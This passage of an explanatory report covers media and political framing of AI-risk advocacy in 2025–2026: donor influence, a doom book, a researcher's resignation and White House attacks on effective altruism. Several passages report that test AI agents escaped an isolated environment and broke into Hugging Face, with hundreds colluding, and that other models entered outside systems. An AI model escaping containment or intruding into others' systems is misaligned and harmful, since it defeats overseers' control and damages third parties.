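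Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought it "convenient" for people who wanted faster AI development to treat the whole safety debate as one company's commercial tactic. The theory also competes with one from AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, which argued in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that company heads had used extinction talk much as the tobacco industry used public relations, and that it had helped them get voluntary rules and a weaker European AI law. Sacks, by contrast, thought the fear was producing strict laws. Fear could in principle do either, in different places, but then it isn't a reliable way for a company to get what it wants.

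The donors do have stakes in Anthropic. Salon (2024) reported that Tallinn led the company's first funding round with $25 million, and asked why someone who feared the race to build advanced AI was funding one of the companies in it. Some people inside the movement ask this too. Campos and Schiff describe a long quarrel over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics thought it had sped up dangerous research, while defenders replied that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, told The Washington Post that there was "a real risk" of many safety advocates being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

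### Conservative reporters and conservative doubters

Conservative outlets applied the theory to particular people. Fox News applied it to Jason Matheny of RAND, and Politico had already reported his links to Open Philanthropy in 2023. The theory was harder to apply to organisations whose members were on the political right.

The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) looked at Humans First, a campaign group that met in a New York church hall in March. Joe Allen, a colleague of Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, was there. Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser, had become known in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. A month later Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", led by Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021.

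The group had grown out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Open Philanthropy. This made some of Trump's supporters suspect that it was "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign for hidden backers. Jordan Schachtel, publisher of the newsletter The Dossier, wrote that "you can change the wrapper on a product". Kremer answered that Humans First had become independent before she joined, and that she had taken nothing from Moskovitz and didn't know who he was. She said stories about chatbots manipulating children had drawn her in.

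The Examiner's evidence supports the account of the group's history but does not disprove her denial. The suspicion did have some basis, because Coefficient Giving had written the previous October that right-of-centre groups benefit from "identifiably right-of-center funders", and that its main donors might not suit some conservative organisations. A critic will read that as advice on disguise. But it also describes an ordinary problem in lobbying, since legislators listen more readily to people from their own side, and funders that openly recruit conservative donors are at least not pretending to be those donors.

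The Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom* reported useful facts about the Future of Life Institute's religious campaign, which relies on trusted local voices. The institute was offering grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for religious projects on AI, and had also supported Buddhist, Muslim and Christian initiatives. When two evangelical ministers wrote to Trump about AI in May 2025, the institute's representatives distributed the letter to journalists.

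The newsletter drew much more from them than they support. It said that the institute was paying churches to adopt a "publicly unpopular" agenda, though surveys show that most Americans want government rules for AI. It also quoted Gerrit Gong, a leader of the Latter-day Saints, as saying "we still need effective altruism", and treated this as an endorsement of the movement. Gong may have meant the movement, or just altruism that works. One of the newsletter's readers objected that his church invests heavily in AI and that he wasn't against it.

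Bannon fits the theory least well. He had attacked technology companies for years, and Allen, reporting for Bannon's programme, had long covered attempts to merge people with machines. On 18 May 2026, Humans First released a letter signed by more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon. They asked the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release, a stricter rule than SB 53. Moskovitz, one of the largest Democratic donors, had no obvious way to buy Bannon's support.

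Bannon had also endorsed a Future of Life Institute declaration, along with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The institute's spokesman boasted that no other issue had united them. The declaration called for "Keeping Humans In Charge", a phrase broad enough to cover lost jobs, children's safety and extinction. Their signatures show that distrust of AI companies crossed party lines, but not that all four expected AI to kill everyone.

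### Money for newsrooms

Donors also pay for some of the journalism about AI, which is awkward for reporters who investigate donors. The best-known example is Bankman-Fried, who invested about $10 million in the news site Semafor. His family's foundation promised ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemics and biosecurity, and it also gave money to The Intercept. In August 2022 the foundation awarded a grant for a project at Future Perfect, the Vox section that covers many of effective altruism's concerns. Vox suspended the project after FTX collapsed.

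Five days after the bankruptcy, Kelsey Piper of Future Perfect published messages in which Bankman-Fried made light of his own talk about ethics. Vox disclosed the grant. Publishing a story that hurt a donor counts in the section's favour, though a newsroom loses little by doing so once the donor is bankrupt.

Vox's Future Perfect section began in 2018 with support from the Rockefeller Foundation, which has no particular attachment to AI risk. Vox now clearly discloses that the BEMC Foundation, whose main funder was an early investor in Anthropic, pays for part of the section. It says funders have no say in what it publishes. Vox's parent company also has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, so readers could suspect its AI coverage of commercial bias in either direction.

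The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a more ambitious scheme, pays reporters' salaries for up to two years and has placed them at NBC News, Bloomberg, Time, The Guardian and other outlets. It also makes grants for single articles, which average $7,600 and sometimes reach $20,000, according to The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*. Coefficient Giving provides a significant part of the centre's money.

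Tarbell says that donors have no involvement in the journalism and that its staff never see an article before publication. A panel of judges scores the applications, and each article carries a line naming Tarbell. The Dossier described that line in its opening paragraph, but claimed near the end that readers have "no way of knowing" why the article exists. The line gives them a way to find out, though it doesn't mention Moskovitz, so they have to discover his connection themselves.

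The newsletter's better objection is that an organisation can influence coverage without editing articles, by choosing which ones to pay for. The newsletter says that Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree, and that the centre's website steers applicants towards subjects such as companies' safety pledges and dangerous capabilities. A reporter who wanted to write about AI in cancer screening might not apply. The safeguards wouldn't prevent this, because they all take effect after a subject has been chosen or once the judges are reading proposals.

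OpenAI has also complained about the fellowships. A company is entitled to ask who pays the journalists covering it, and editors should answer. But OpenAI has its own financial ties to the press. The Washington Post, for example, disclosed in its investigation of the movement's influencers that it had a content partnership with OpenAI.

No study appears to have compared Tarbell-funded articles with others on the same subject, or followed reporters' work before and after a fellowship. Research on other donors gives some guidance. *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), by Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright, examined non-profit international news outlets. It found that foundations did not try to dictate content, but their money encouraged longer reports in broad subject areas the funders supported. If funding for AI coverage works the same way, donors are more likely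 to affect how much newspapers write about safety than what a given reporter concludes about it.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gave critics the whole argument in one place. They argue that a misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, and they call for an international treaty to halt work on such AI. They devote the middle of the book to a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers, although the movement had spent a decade asking journalists not to compare its fears to fiction.

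In The Guardian, David Shariatmadari found the book clear and took its conclusions seriously, though he found them hard to accept. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found it readable but "fatally flawed", and thought people should worry instead about real problems such as climate change. His review combines two frames, science fiction and rival causes. Unlike Nature's editors in 2023, he assessed the argument before recommending that people ignore it. The Atlantic titled the science writer Adam Becker's review *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying*. Becker thought the book did not make a scientific case and that such warnings help AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful. But the treaty the book proposes would shut down those companies' most important projects.

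The most useful criticism came from people closer to the subject. Clara Collier complained in the magazine Asterisk that the book's argument requires AI to go from manageable to unbeatable very quickly, and that the book hardly defends this assumption. If the change is gradual, engineers can learn from misbehaving systems that are still weak enough to correct. Campos and Schiff trace this disagreement to about 2015. Yudkowsky's institute expected sudden progress and thought the technical problem was extremely hard, whereas Amodei, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky expected slower change and more chances to learn. Most of the movement's later quarrels, including the one about working for AI companies, follow from that difference.

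Future Perfect, a section with funding from an early Anthropic investor's foundation, published one of the more sceptical reviews of the book. Sigal Samuel wrote it, under a headline that described "AI will kill everyone" as a worldview and not an argument. These few articles can't represent all the coverage, but they show that reviewers with a whole book could discuss its reasoning, which reporters had found difficult with a one-sentence statement.

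The book returned to the news in spring 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary talk from "doomers". Campaigners who predict everyone's death should expect some listeners to be desperate. But a post about a widely read book is weak evidence of why someone committed a crime, and Yudkowsky and Soares had called for a treaty between governments.

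### Officials after Claude Mythos

That same spring the administration started to worry about AI itself. Anthropic had given about 50 companies access to a preview of Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that officials considered it a danger to national security. The White House opposed the company's plan to expand access to 120 companies. The National Security Agency, meanwhile, was using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

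On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring companies to share safety tests with the government. Platformer, drawing partly on reporting by The New York Times, reported that officials were now discussing an executive order that could lead to government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, would review them.

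The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, joked that Sacks's "doomer industrial complex" now included federal agencies. The joke stretches the word "doomer", because these officials feared that hostile states or criminals would use a model to attack American networks, and nothing in the account suggests that they expected AI to escape control and kill everyone. Even so, officials with access to the model took its abilities seriously, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic invented the danger to win favourable rules. They were also trying to label the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose, which would be surprising if Anthropic had succeeded in capturing its regulators.

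Sacks had left his post by then and soon started his own political fund, but he, or at least his side, kept some influence. Fortune's *David Sacks* includes a headline from 22 May, four days after Bannon and the others published their letter, reporting that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI.

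## A viral resignation and a White House campaign, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About a week after OpenAI announced the break-in, Anthropic admitted that its own models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable laws, but the Hugging Face break-in was real and involved the agents of Anthropic's chief rival.

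On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, reported 1,300. Six weeks later a resignation drew more attention than the letter.

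### Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Lichtenberg reports that three of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly backed Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

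The next day, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight". But X counts views, and one person can account for several. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* put the main post at over 115 million views on 9 September. Fortune put it above 150 million on the afternoon of 10 September, and The Stanford Review put it at 175 million by the end of October.

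Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, who had investigated the movement's donors in 2024, called the risk "scary as hell". A former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

### How outlets portrayed him

Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what AI developers believe, and reporters both weakened and strengthened it. Huamani wrote that only "some working on AI development" thought it could threaten human life. The headline of Forlini's (2026) commentary in Fortune, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, presented the belief as Coxon's own forecast. Hubinger's supporting estimate didn't quite match Coxon's sentence either. He gave 10 per cent within a decade, which from September 2026 runs to 2036, so a reader who combined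 his figure with Coxon's date would get a prediction neither man had made.

Huamani's article for the Associated Press gave the plainest account. She reported Coxon's claims alongside the summer's break-ins, the two companies' plans to sell shares and their race with Chinese rivals. She noted that neither company had immediately replied, and she did not refer to any film to explain the danger. Her one potentially misleading detail was that Coxon had spent three years at "both" companies, since he had been at Anthropic for four months.

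Axios looked into Coxon's finances and reported that he left Anthropic with no shares, because employees must stay six months before they own any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told the site. He was responding to a popular theory that extinction talk is advertising for AI companies. However, he kept his equity in OpenAI, and anyone who thinks that frightening people raises a company's value could say that his post raised OpenAI's too. Losing the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but little evidence that he was right.

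Coxon also admitted in the interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. In his post he had written that neither company was acting responsibly, but Axios did not compare the two statements.

Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* suggested that his famous sentence would sound best from somebody at a campfire with a flashlight under their chin. The joke likens his warning to a ghost story, much as other coverage likened such warnings to science fiction. Coxon had encouraged the comparison a little by praising "AI 2027" and "AI 2040", which Gizmodo described as speculative fiction and The Stanford Review as doomsday "models". Despite its headline, the Gizmodo article is informative. It reports that Coxon had disclosed no secrets, that his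 main subject was the race between companies, and that he had given The Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. It also includes his objection to the word "doomer", which he had told Time was "kind of insane" because the heads of AI companies say much the same in public.

Forlini wanted evidence from Coxon, but she wrote that he had published no emails or screenshots and had not named any project that companies should stop or any leader who should resign. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was not a whistleblower because he had revealed nothing private about either company.

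Their demand suits one of Coxon's two claims. Anyone who writes that a company behaves irresponsibly is accusing particular people, who can't answer without details. But his other claim, that advanced AI may escape control, is a forecast, and a leaked email would do little to support it. The most relevant evidence was already public, in the companies' own accounts of what their models had done that summer. Coxon had also mentioned a remedy, though he gave no terms for it. In a passage that The Stanford Review quotes, he wrote that the Hugging Face attack had made "pacing agreements" between American laboratories more viable.

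Forlini did not think he had done more harm than good. She admired him for giving up the shares and hoped other researchers would now speak, and in more detail. Her complaint was that the post contained nothing she could pass on to a friend, an arts reporter who had asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse.

### Why this warning spread

People with much better credentials had already made Coxon's argument. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", in a post that drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. His post drew about a million views in 48 hours, while Coxon's drew over 150 times as many in roughly the same time.

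Lichtenberg offers two explanations. The first is that Americans had turned against the AI industry over its data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run the models. Opposition to them barely existed when Hinton and Leike resigned, and became a majority view only in February and March 2026. In the first three months of the year, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it. People who already distrusted AI companies over their electricity bills were ready to believe more serious accusations against them.

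This is plausible, but Sharma's resignation is a problem for it. Lichtenberg places it "at almost exactly the inflection point" in public opinion, so it should have spread further than Leike's, but it seems to have spread much less. Something else must have changed between February and September. Coxon told Wired that the recent escapes from test environments explained his timing, and Forlini agreed that the Hugging Face attack, in which an AI system broke into a company's computers, had given people a concrete example.

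Lichtenberg's second explanation is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. Somebody voices a belief, other people repeat it, and the repetition makes it seem more plausible. Each new person relies partly on the apparent agreement of everyone before them, so a small accident at the start can have a large effect, such as an influential account sharing one post and missing another with the same content. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, and Lichtenberg rightly concludes that the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Hinton or Sharma.

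This explanation would fit any post that spread. Testing it would require a record of who shared the post, when, and whether they had already seen others share it. Lichtenberg also forgets his own caution when he writes that "over 100 million accounts" had shown politicians that they could now discuss extinction safely. The figure counts views rather than accounts, and people can view a post without agreeing with it, as Lorenz presumably did.

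### Trump's "hoax" and the Pentagon's slogan

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the American government and the leading laboratories to work together to limit the speed of AI development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within hours.

On Monday 14 September, President Trump told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, that robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. In his posts, Trump compared the fear of AI to his impeachments. In one post quoted by Mother Jones, he wrote that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about climate change, and that his readers would soon learn whom those people were "working for".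 This implied that donors were influencing them, but he didn't name anyone.

By the following day, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. The post came from the office of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive. Michael told Fox News on 15 September that Amodei's call for a slowdown came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Singer believes this interview was the first public attempt to trace the call to effective altruism. Two days after the interview, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported on an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

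Other officials joined in. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, spoke of "defective altruism" and of "sanctimonious rhetoric" intended to force the armed forces into submission. The second complaint fits a dispute from February, when Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that operate without human intervention. The complaint has little to do with extinction. Sacks repeated his charge about a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

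The administration had its own reasons to oppose a slowdown. Officials feared losing ground to China, and AI companies' shares had lifted the whole American stock market. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety before it could lead to legislation. That is an interpretation of motives, but it fits the timing. The slogan appeared within days of Amodei's essay, although Anthropic's links to effective altruism had been public for years.

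The White House was less united than the posts suggested. Citing The Wall Street Journal, The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* reported that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had been meeting almost daily with officials who wanted more safeguards. The meetings began after Sacks persuaded Trump, in a last-minute phone call in May, to drop an executive order on oversight of new models. Wiles and Bessent later got Trump to sign a weaker version, and nobody has suggested that effective altruists recruited either of them.

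Not all of Trump's supporters shared his enthusiasm for AI. The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026) described Amy Kremer of Humans First telling conservatives at a protest against data centres in West Virginia that it was all right to push back. Steve Bannon joined Bernie Sanders in demanding a pause, and Republican strategists were worried about the midterm elections. Trump dismissed a proposed international agreement to restrict AI as a "globalist scheme of control".

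### The memo

On 24 September Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a memo attacking effective altruism was circulating inside the White House. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. Press coverage soon dropped that distinction, and by November the news agency AFP was calling it "a White House memo". According to Singer, the author had titled it an opposition research file, the kind of document campaigns compile about rival candidates.

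The memo's author claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and hypothetical future people and machine minds over living Americans. This is the rival-causes frame again, but with Americans as the neglected group. Dylan Matthews, criticizing the movement in 2015, feared that AI was taking money from poor people abroad, whereas the memo's author objects to giving those people priority at all.

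Some of the charges have a basis. Effective altruists count a foreigner's life as equal to a citizen's, and some work on shrimp welfare. But they don't all rank causes the same way, and the fear of AI doesn't depend on the ranking, because a superhuman system that nobody could control would be as dangerous to American families as to anyone else.

The author also names Amodei as one of the people who "built" the movement's network. Amodei does have ties to it. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy, and Time found deep links to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But having friends and relatives in a movement is different from founding it, and both Amodeis deny belonging. "I don't identify with that terminology," Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025. The denials deserve some caution, since Anthropic benefits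 from this distance while the administration is hostile. Still, the memo's author offers little evidence against them beyond family and social ties.

The rest of the memo covers abortion, veganism, rights for digital minds and Sam Bankman-Fried. Curi and Caputo point out that the author never directly ties these to Amodei. Their sources said Trump's allies targeted Amodei because they thought his politics made him an easy opponent. A senior official recalled advising against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird".

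Trump had ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", and on 8 October he posted that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY!" Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026) noted that the government's website was still at AI.gov, while SI.gov led to an error page. The new name was an odd choice for people who wanted to calm the public, because Nick Bostrom had used it in the title of his book about how such machines could destroy humanity.

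### Critics on the right, in the centre and on the left

The New York Post combined criticism of the movement's donors with culture-war attacks. In the passages that Mother Jones quotes, the Post describes effective altruists as a wealthy "group of woke elitists" and as globalists who believe in open borders. It lists climate change and strict AI regulation among the causes they fund, but doesn't mention malaria. Forlini shows why effective altruists are easy to caricature this way. In a 2024 survey, about 70 per cent of them leaned left and 75 per cent were white, and their average age was 32. Some have argued for open borders.

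The Post's second story was about the private life of Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It reported that his partner is a well-known sex writer. It barely discussed his work and did not address whether a misaligned machine would resist being switched off.

The Daily Caller called the movement "The AI Doomsday Cartel", which suggests both money and conspiracy. An earlier Daily Caller News Foundation commentary had combined more of the old charges, saying that effective altruists were "obsessed with science fiction scenarios", promoted "self-serving licensing schemes" and didn't care if they killed well-paid jobs. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* called the movement a "secular cult". It focused on Peter Singer's view that newborn babies do not have the same claim to life as self-aware people, and on a 2015 article in which William MacAskill and Amanda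 Askell argued that killing predators could reduce animal suffering. Critics of the movement's ethics can fairly raise both subjects, but neither has any bearing on AI.

Yáñez-Richards reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. The Economist also invoked Lenin, more cautiously, in a cover leader that the Hindustan Times republished. It argued that people who believe they act for all humanity, including trillions of the unborn, can come to think they understand others' interests better than those people do. It called the charge that effective altruists are fanatics "too crude" and admitted that they were hardly about to bring back the guillotine. It also credited them with predicting AI's rapid progress and noted that recent incidents resembled scenarios from their old blog posts.

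The Economist worries most about power. It fears that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with the technology. It applies their own argument to them, since a small group pursuing one mistaken goal could do great harm, just as a machine could. This is a serious objection to anyone who wants a few careful companies to control AI, but a weaker one to campaigners who want those companies to stop, or who want governments to decide. The leader also objects, as Matthews had earlier, to letting a small chance of extinction outweigh the needs of living people. That objection doesn't apply to anyone who puts the chance at one in ten within a decade.

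On the left, The New Republic argued on 12 October that effective altruism gives the very rich a moral excuse, because if the best action is the one with the highest return, making a fortune can count as a step towards a better world. The magazine had good evidence in Bankman-Fried, who admitted to a journalist that his talk of ethics had been partly a cover. It conceded that the movement's more humble members often fund worthy projects.

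The magazine then took a charity that helps former prisoners find work for $10,000 a week and calculated that the same sum spent on mosquito nets could save as many as eight lives. This assumes that a net costs as little as $2 and that 600 nets save one child. At the $4,100 per death averted that GiveWell expects from its grant in the Congo, the figure is between two and three. The former prisoners still lose the comparison, and the magazine objects to ranking people's needs in this way at all. But its examples resemble the memo's, in that a former prisoner, a blind American who needs a guide dog and the patients of an American children's hospital all lose out to people in poorer countries.

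Mother Jones wrote about the attackers, arguing that Trump and his officials regard AI as a large, dangerous dog that only a masculine owner can control. It cited their language, above all the word "dominant". It also quoted the activist Christopher Rufo, who joked that no committee with a "they/them" on it could make good decisions about AI. Fred Turner, a historian of technology at Stanford, told the magazine that Trump turns policy arguments into name-calling, where he can display a kind of machismo. This explains the campaign's tone better than its aim. China and the stock market are more obvious reasons for the aim. Mother Jones itself used some guilt by association when it mentioned that a violent group, the Zizians, had roots in effective altruism, which proves nothing about AI, just as the detail about Soares's partner doesn't.

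| Critic | Frame | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| New York Post | Donor influence | Rich elitists impose their own values |
| The memo | Rival causes | The movement puts foreigners, animals and machines before Americans |
| Daily Caller News Foundation | Science fiction and rival causes | Imaginary dangers cost real jobs |
| The Stanford Review | Donor influence | A funded network organised the alarm |
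| The Economist | Rival causes | Moral arithmetic overrides living people and may justify rule by a few |
| The New Republic | Donor influence and rival causes | Moral arithmetic excuses great wealth |
| Mother Jones | None of the three | The administration treats AI as a test of manhood |

### What the connections prove

The Stanford Review made the most detailed case that the whole sequence was planned, claiming to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-enforced slowdown. Michael had made a similar claim on Fox News, describing "a coordinated campaign to scare people" that would benefit established companies.

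The newspaper's best evidence comes from the day Coxon resigned. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. One belonged to Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, a non-profit that had helped to organise the employees' letter. Another belonged to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027". Somebody had probably told them to expect the thread, though they may have read the interview and gone looking for Coxon. So Coxon planned his publicity, and some campaigners probably knew about it. Publishers and companies do the same when they launch something, and Gizmodo had already told its readers about the exclusive.

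The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute both back Encode AI, and both appear among the largest donors to Redwood Research, as does Coefficient Giving. Redwood and another safety group, METR, wrote the 91-page independent report on the Hugging Face attack. Several of the people who wrote it had worked for organisations connected with effective altruism, and one is married to Paul Christiano, who once shared a home with Amodei. This evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these groups are not independent of one another, and a journalist who cites all of them should tell readers so.

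But their word isn't the only evidence of the attack itself, since OpenAI admitted it. METR's findings are also less alarming on one point than the account in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. The Stanford Review wrote that more than 1,200 agents colluded to escape, while METR reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 joined the attack.

Other links are much weaker. Page Hedley helps lead Guidelight AI Standards, which also supported the letter. He had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but he started there in 2024, more than a year after the fund collapsed. His colleague Steven Adler had worked for the Roots of Progress Institute, whose mission is to promote technological progress. The newspaper also reports that Redwood's founder once dated Bankman-Fried's former girlfriend, and it repeatedly mentions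 that someone has an account on the Effective Altruism Forum, which anybody can open.

AI safety is a small field with a few large funders, so almost any two people in it will share a donor, a former employer or a friend. The newspaper would have found much the same links if each of these people had acted alone. To show that they had planned together, it would need evidence that only a plan would produce, such as shared drafts, messages about timing or a payment for a particular act. It could also have looked for researchers with the same donors who refused to sign the letter.

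Its method counts too many people as part of the network. Peter Thiel helped found The Stanford Review in the 1980s, and The New Republic lists him among the billionaires who have funded parts of the movement. By the newspaper's standards, that would make it part of the network too. Yet Thiel is one of the fiercest opponents of AI regulation and, Salon reports, has referred to the technology's critics as "the Antichrist".

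If there was a single plan, it is hard to say whom it was meant to benefit, because established companies were on both sides. The memo puts Amodei at the centre of the movement, but Coxon publicly accused Amodei's company of gambling with people's lives while it was preparing to sell shares. Altman and Musk, who compete with Amodei and don't belong to the movement, endorsed his essay. Musk then joined Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang in advising Trump against an industry-funded regulator.

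The Stanford Review treats Congress as part of the operation too. Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, and Anthropic ranked second among his campaign contributors. In 2024, though, Lieu had been asking campaigners what harm they were trying to prevent. The break-in at Hugging Face gave him an example, which he cited in his press release. Anthropic's support may also have influenced him, but a list of donations can't show how much each mattered.

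Even proof of coordination would not settle whether the warnings about AI are true, because people can organise in support of a true claim. The student newspaper concedes that a slowdown "could very well" reduce existential risk. It then asks whether AI safety is a cover for the network's "ultimate motives", without saying what those might be.

### The movement's answer

Singer replied in an essay for Project Syndicate that he had first taken the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He asked how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He cited GiveWell's estimate that the more than $2.6 billion in donations it has directed will save over 340,000 lives. His own charity, The Life You Can Save, has raised more than $140 million.

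Singer responds more sharply to the memo, which describes him as the movement's philosophical reference point and the thinker behind the "AI-doom pipeline". He thinks this exaggerates his importance, and he objects that the memo digs up his most controversial opinions without showing that they influenced anyone else in the movement. He also says that he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction.

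The administration was attacking effective altruism's influence on AI policy. Singer's charitable record, including malaria nets, answers the accusation that the movement is dystopian but does not justify that influence. His position on AI has shifted somewhat. He now regards controlling AI as an urgent problem, even if the worst outcome falls short of extinction, and he cites Bill Gates's recent remark that AI could cause a billion deaths. He fears that Trump will make AI safety a partisan issue, as he did with climate change, and so prevent the international cooperation it needs.

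Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more conciliatory. He told AFP, in an article Khaleej Times published on 9 November, that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them honestly, and that it could explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity because people had become curious. He said "We're on an up right now" after several difficult years following the collapse of FTX, and pointed to attendance at the movement's conference in New York in mid-October. Attendance at one conference is weak evidence of recovery, and people may also have come because they felt under attack.

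Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the pledge organisation Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if this means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Without a leader, a movement can't easily disown a foolish member or answer a slogan on the day it appears, and outsiders can't easily hold it responsible for what its richest members do.

Members had answered the cult accusation before the campaign began. Matthew Adelstein, the student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune (2025) that he would like to see the cult that saved 50,000 lives a year. He added that wealthy people agreeing a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". That is true, but it doesn't answer critics who object to the influence that wealth buys.

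The movement's largest funder kept giving, and at the end of November it again raised its pledges for global health. It is still unclear whether any public body has begun investigating the funders. AFP's November article mentions no investigation, though accusations of a cartel and a coordinated campaign would seem likely to prompt one.

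## How often the three frames appear in the news

The BBC's 2012 Terminator picture, Time's "THE END OF HUMANITY" cover and Politico's report on the Horizon fellowships are famous because people argued about them, so they may not be typical of the coverage. Critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt have made claims about what journalists usually report and leave out, and testing those claims requires counting articles.

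### How researchers count frames

In a content analysis, researchers choose outlets, dates and search words, and collect either every matching article or a random sample. Then they write coding rules. For the science-fiction frame, coders might mark any article that compares real AI to a film or novel, but leave out film reviews. Two or more people independently apply the rules to the same articles, and the researchers compare the results.

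Simple agreement is misleading when a frame is rare. If two coders each mark five of 100 articles as being about extinction, with no overlap, they still agree on the other 90. Many researchers therefore use measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In large samples, software does most of the coding, and researchers check it against people's coding of a smaller set. They measure recall, the share of the cases people marked that the software also found, and precision, the share of the software's finds that were correct.

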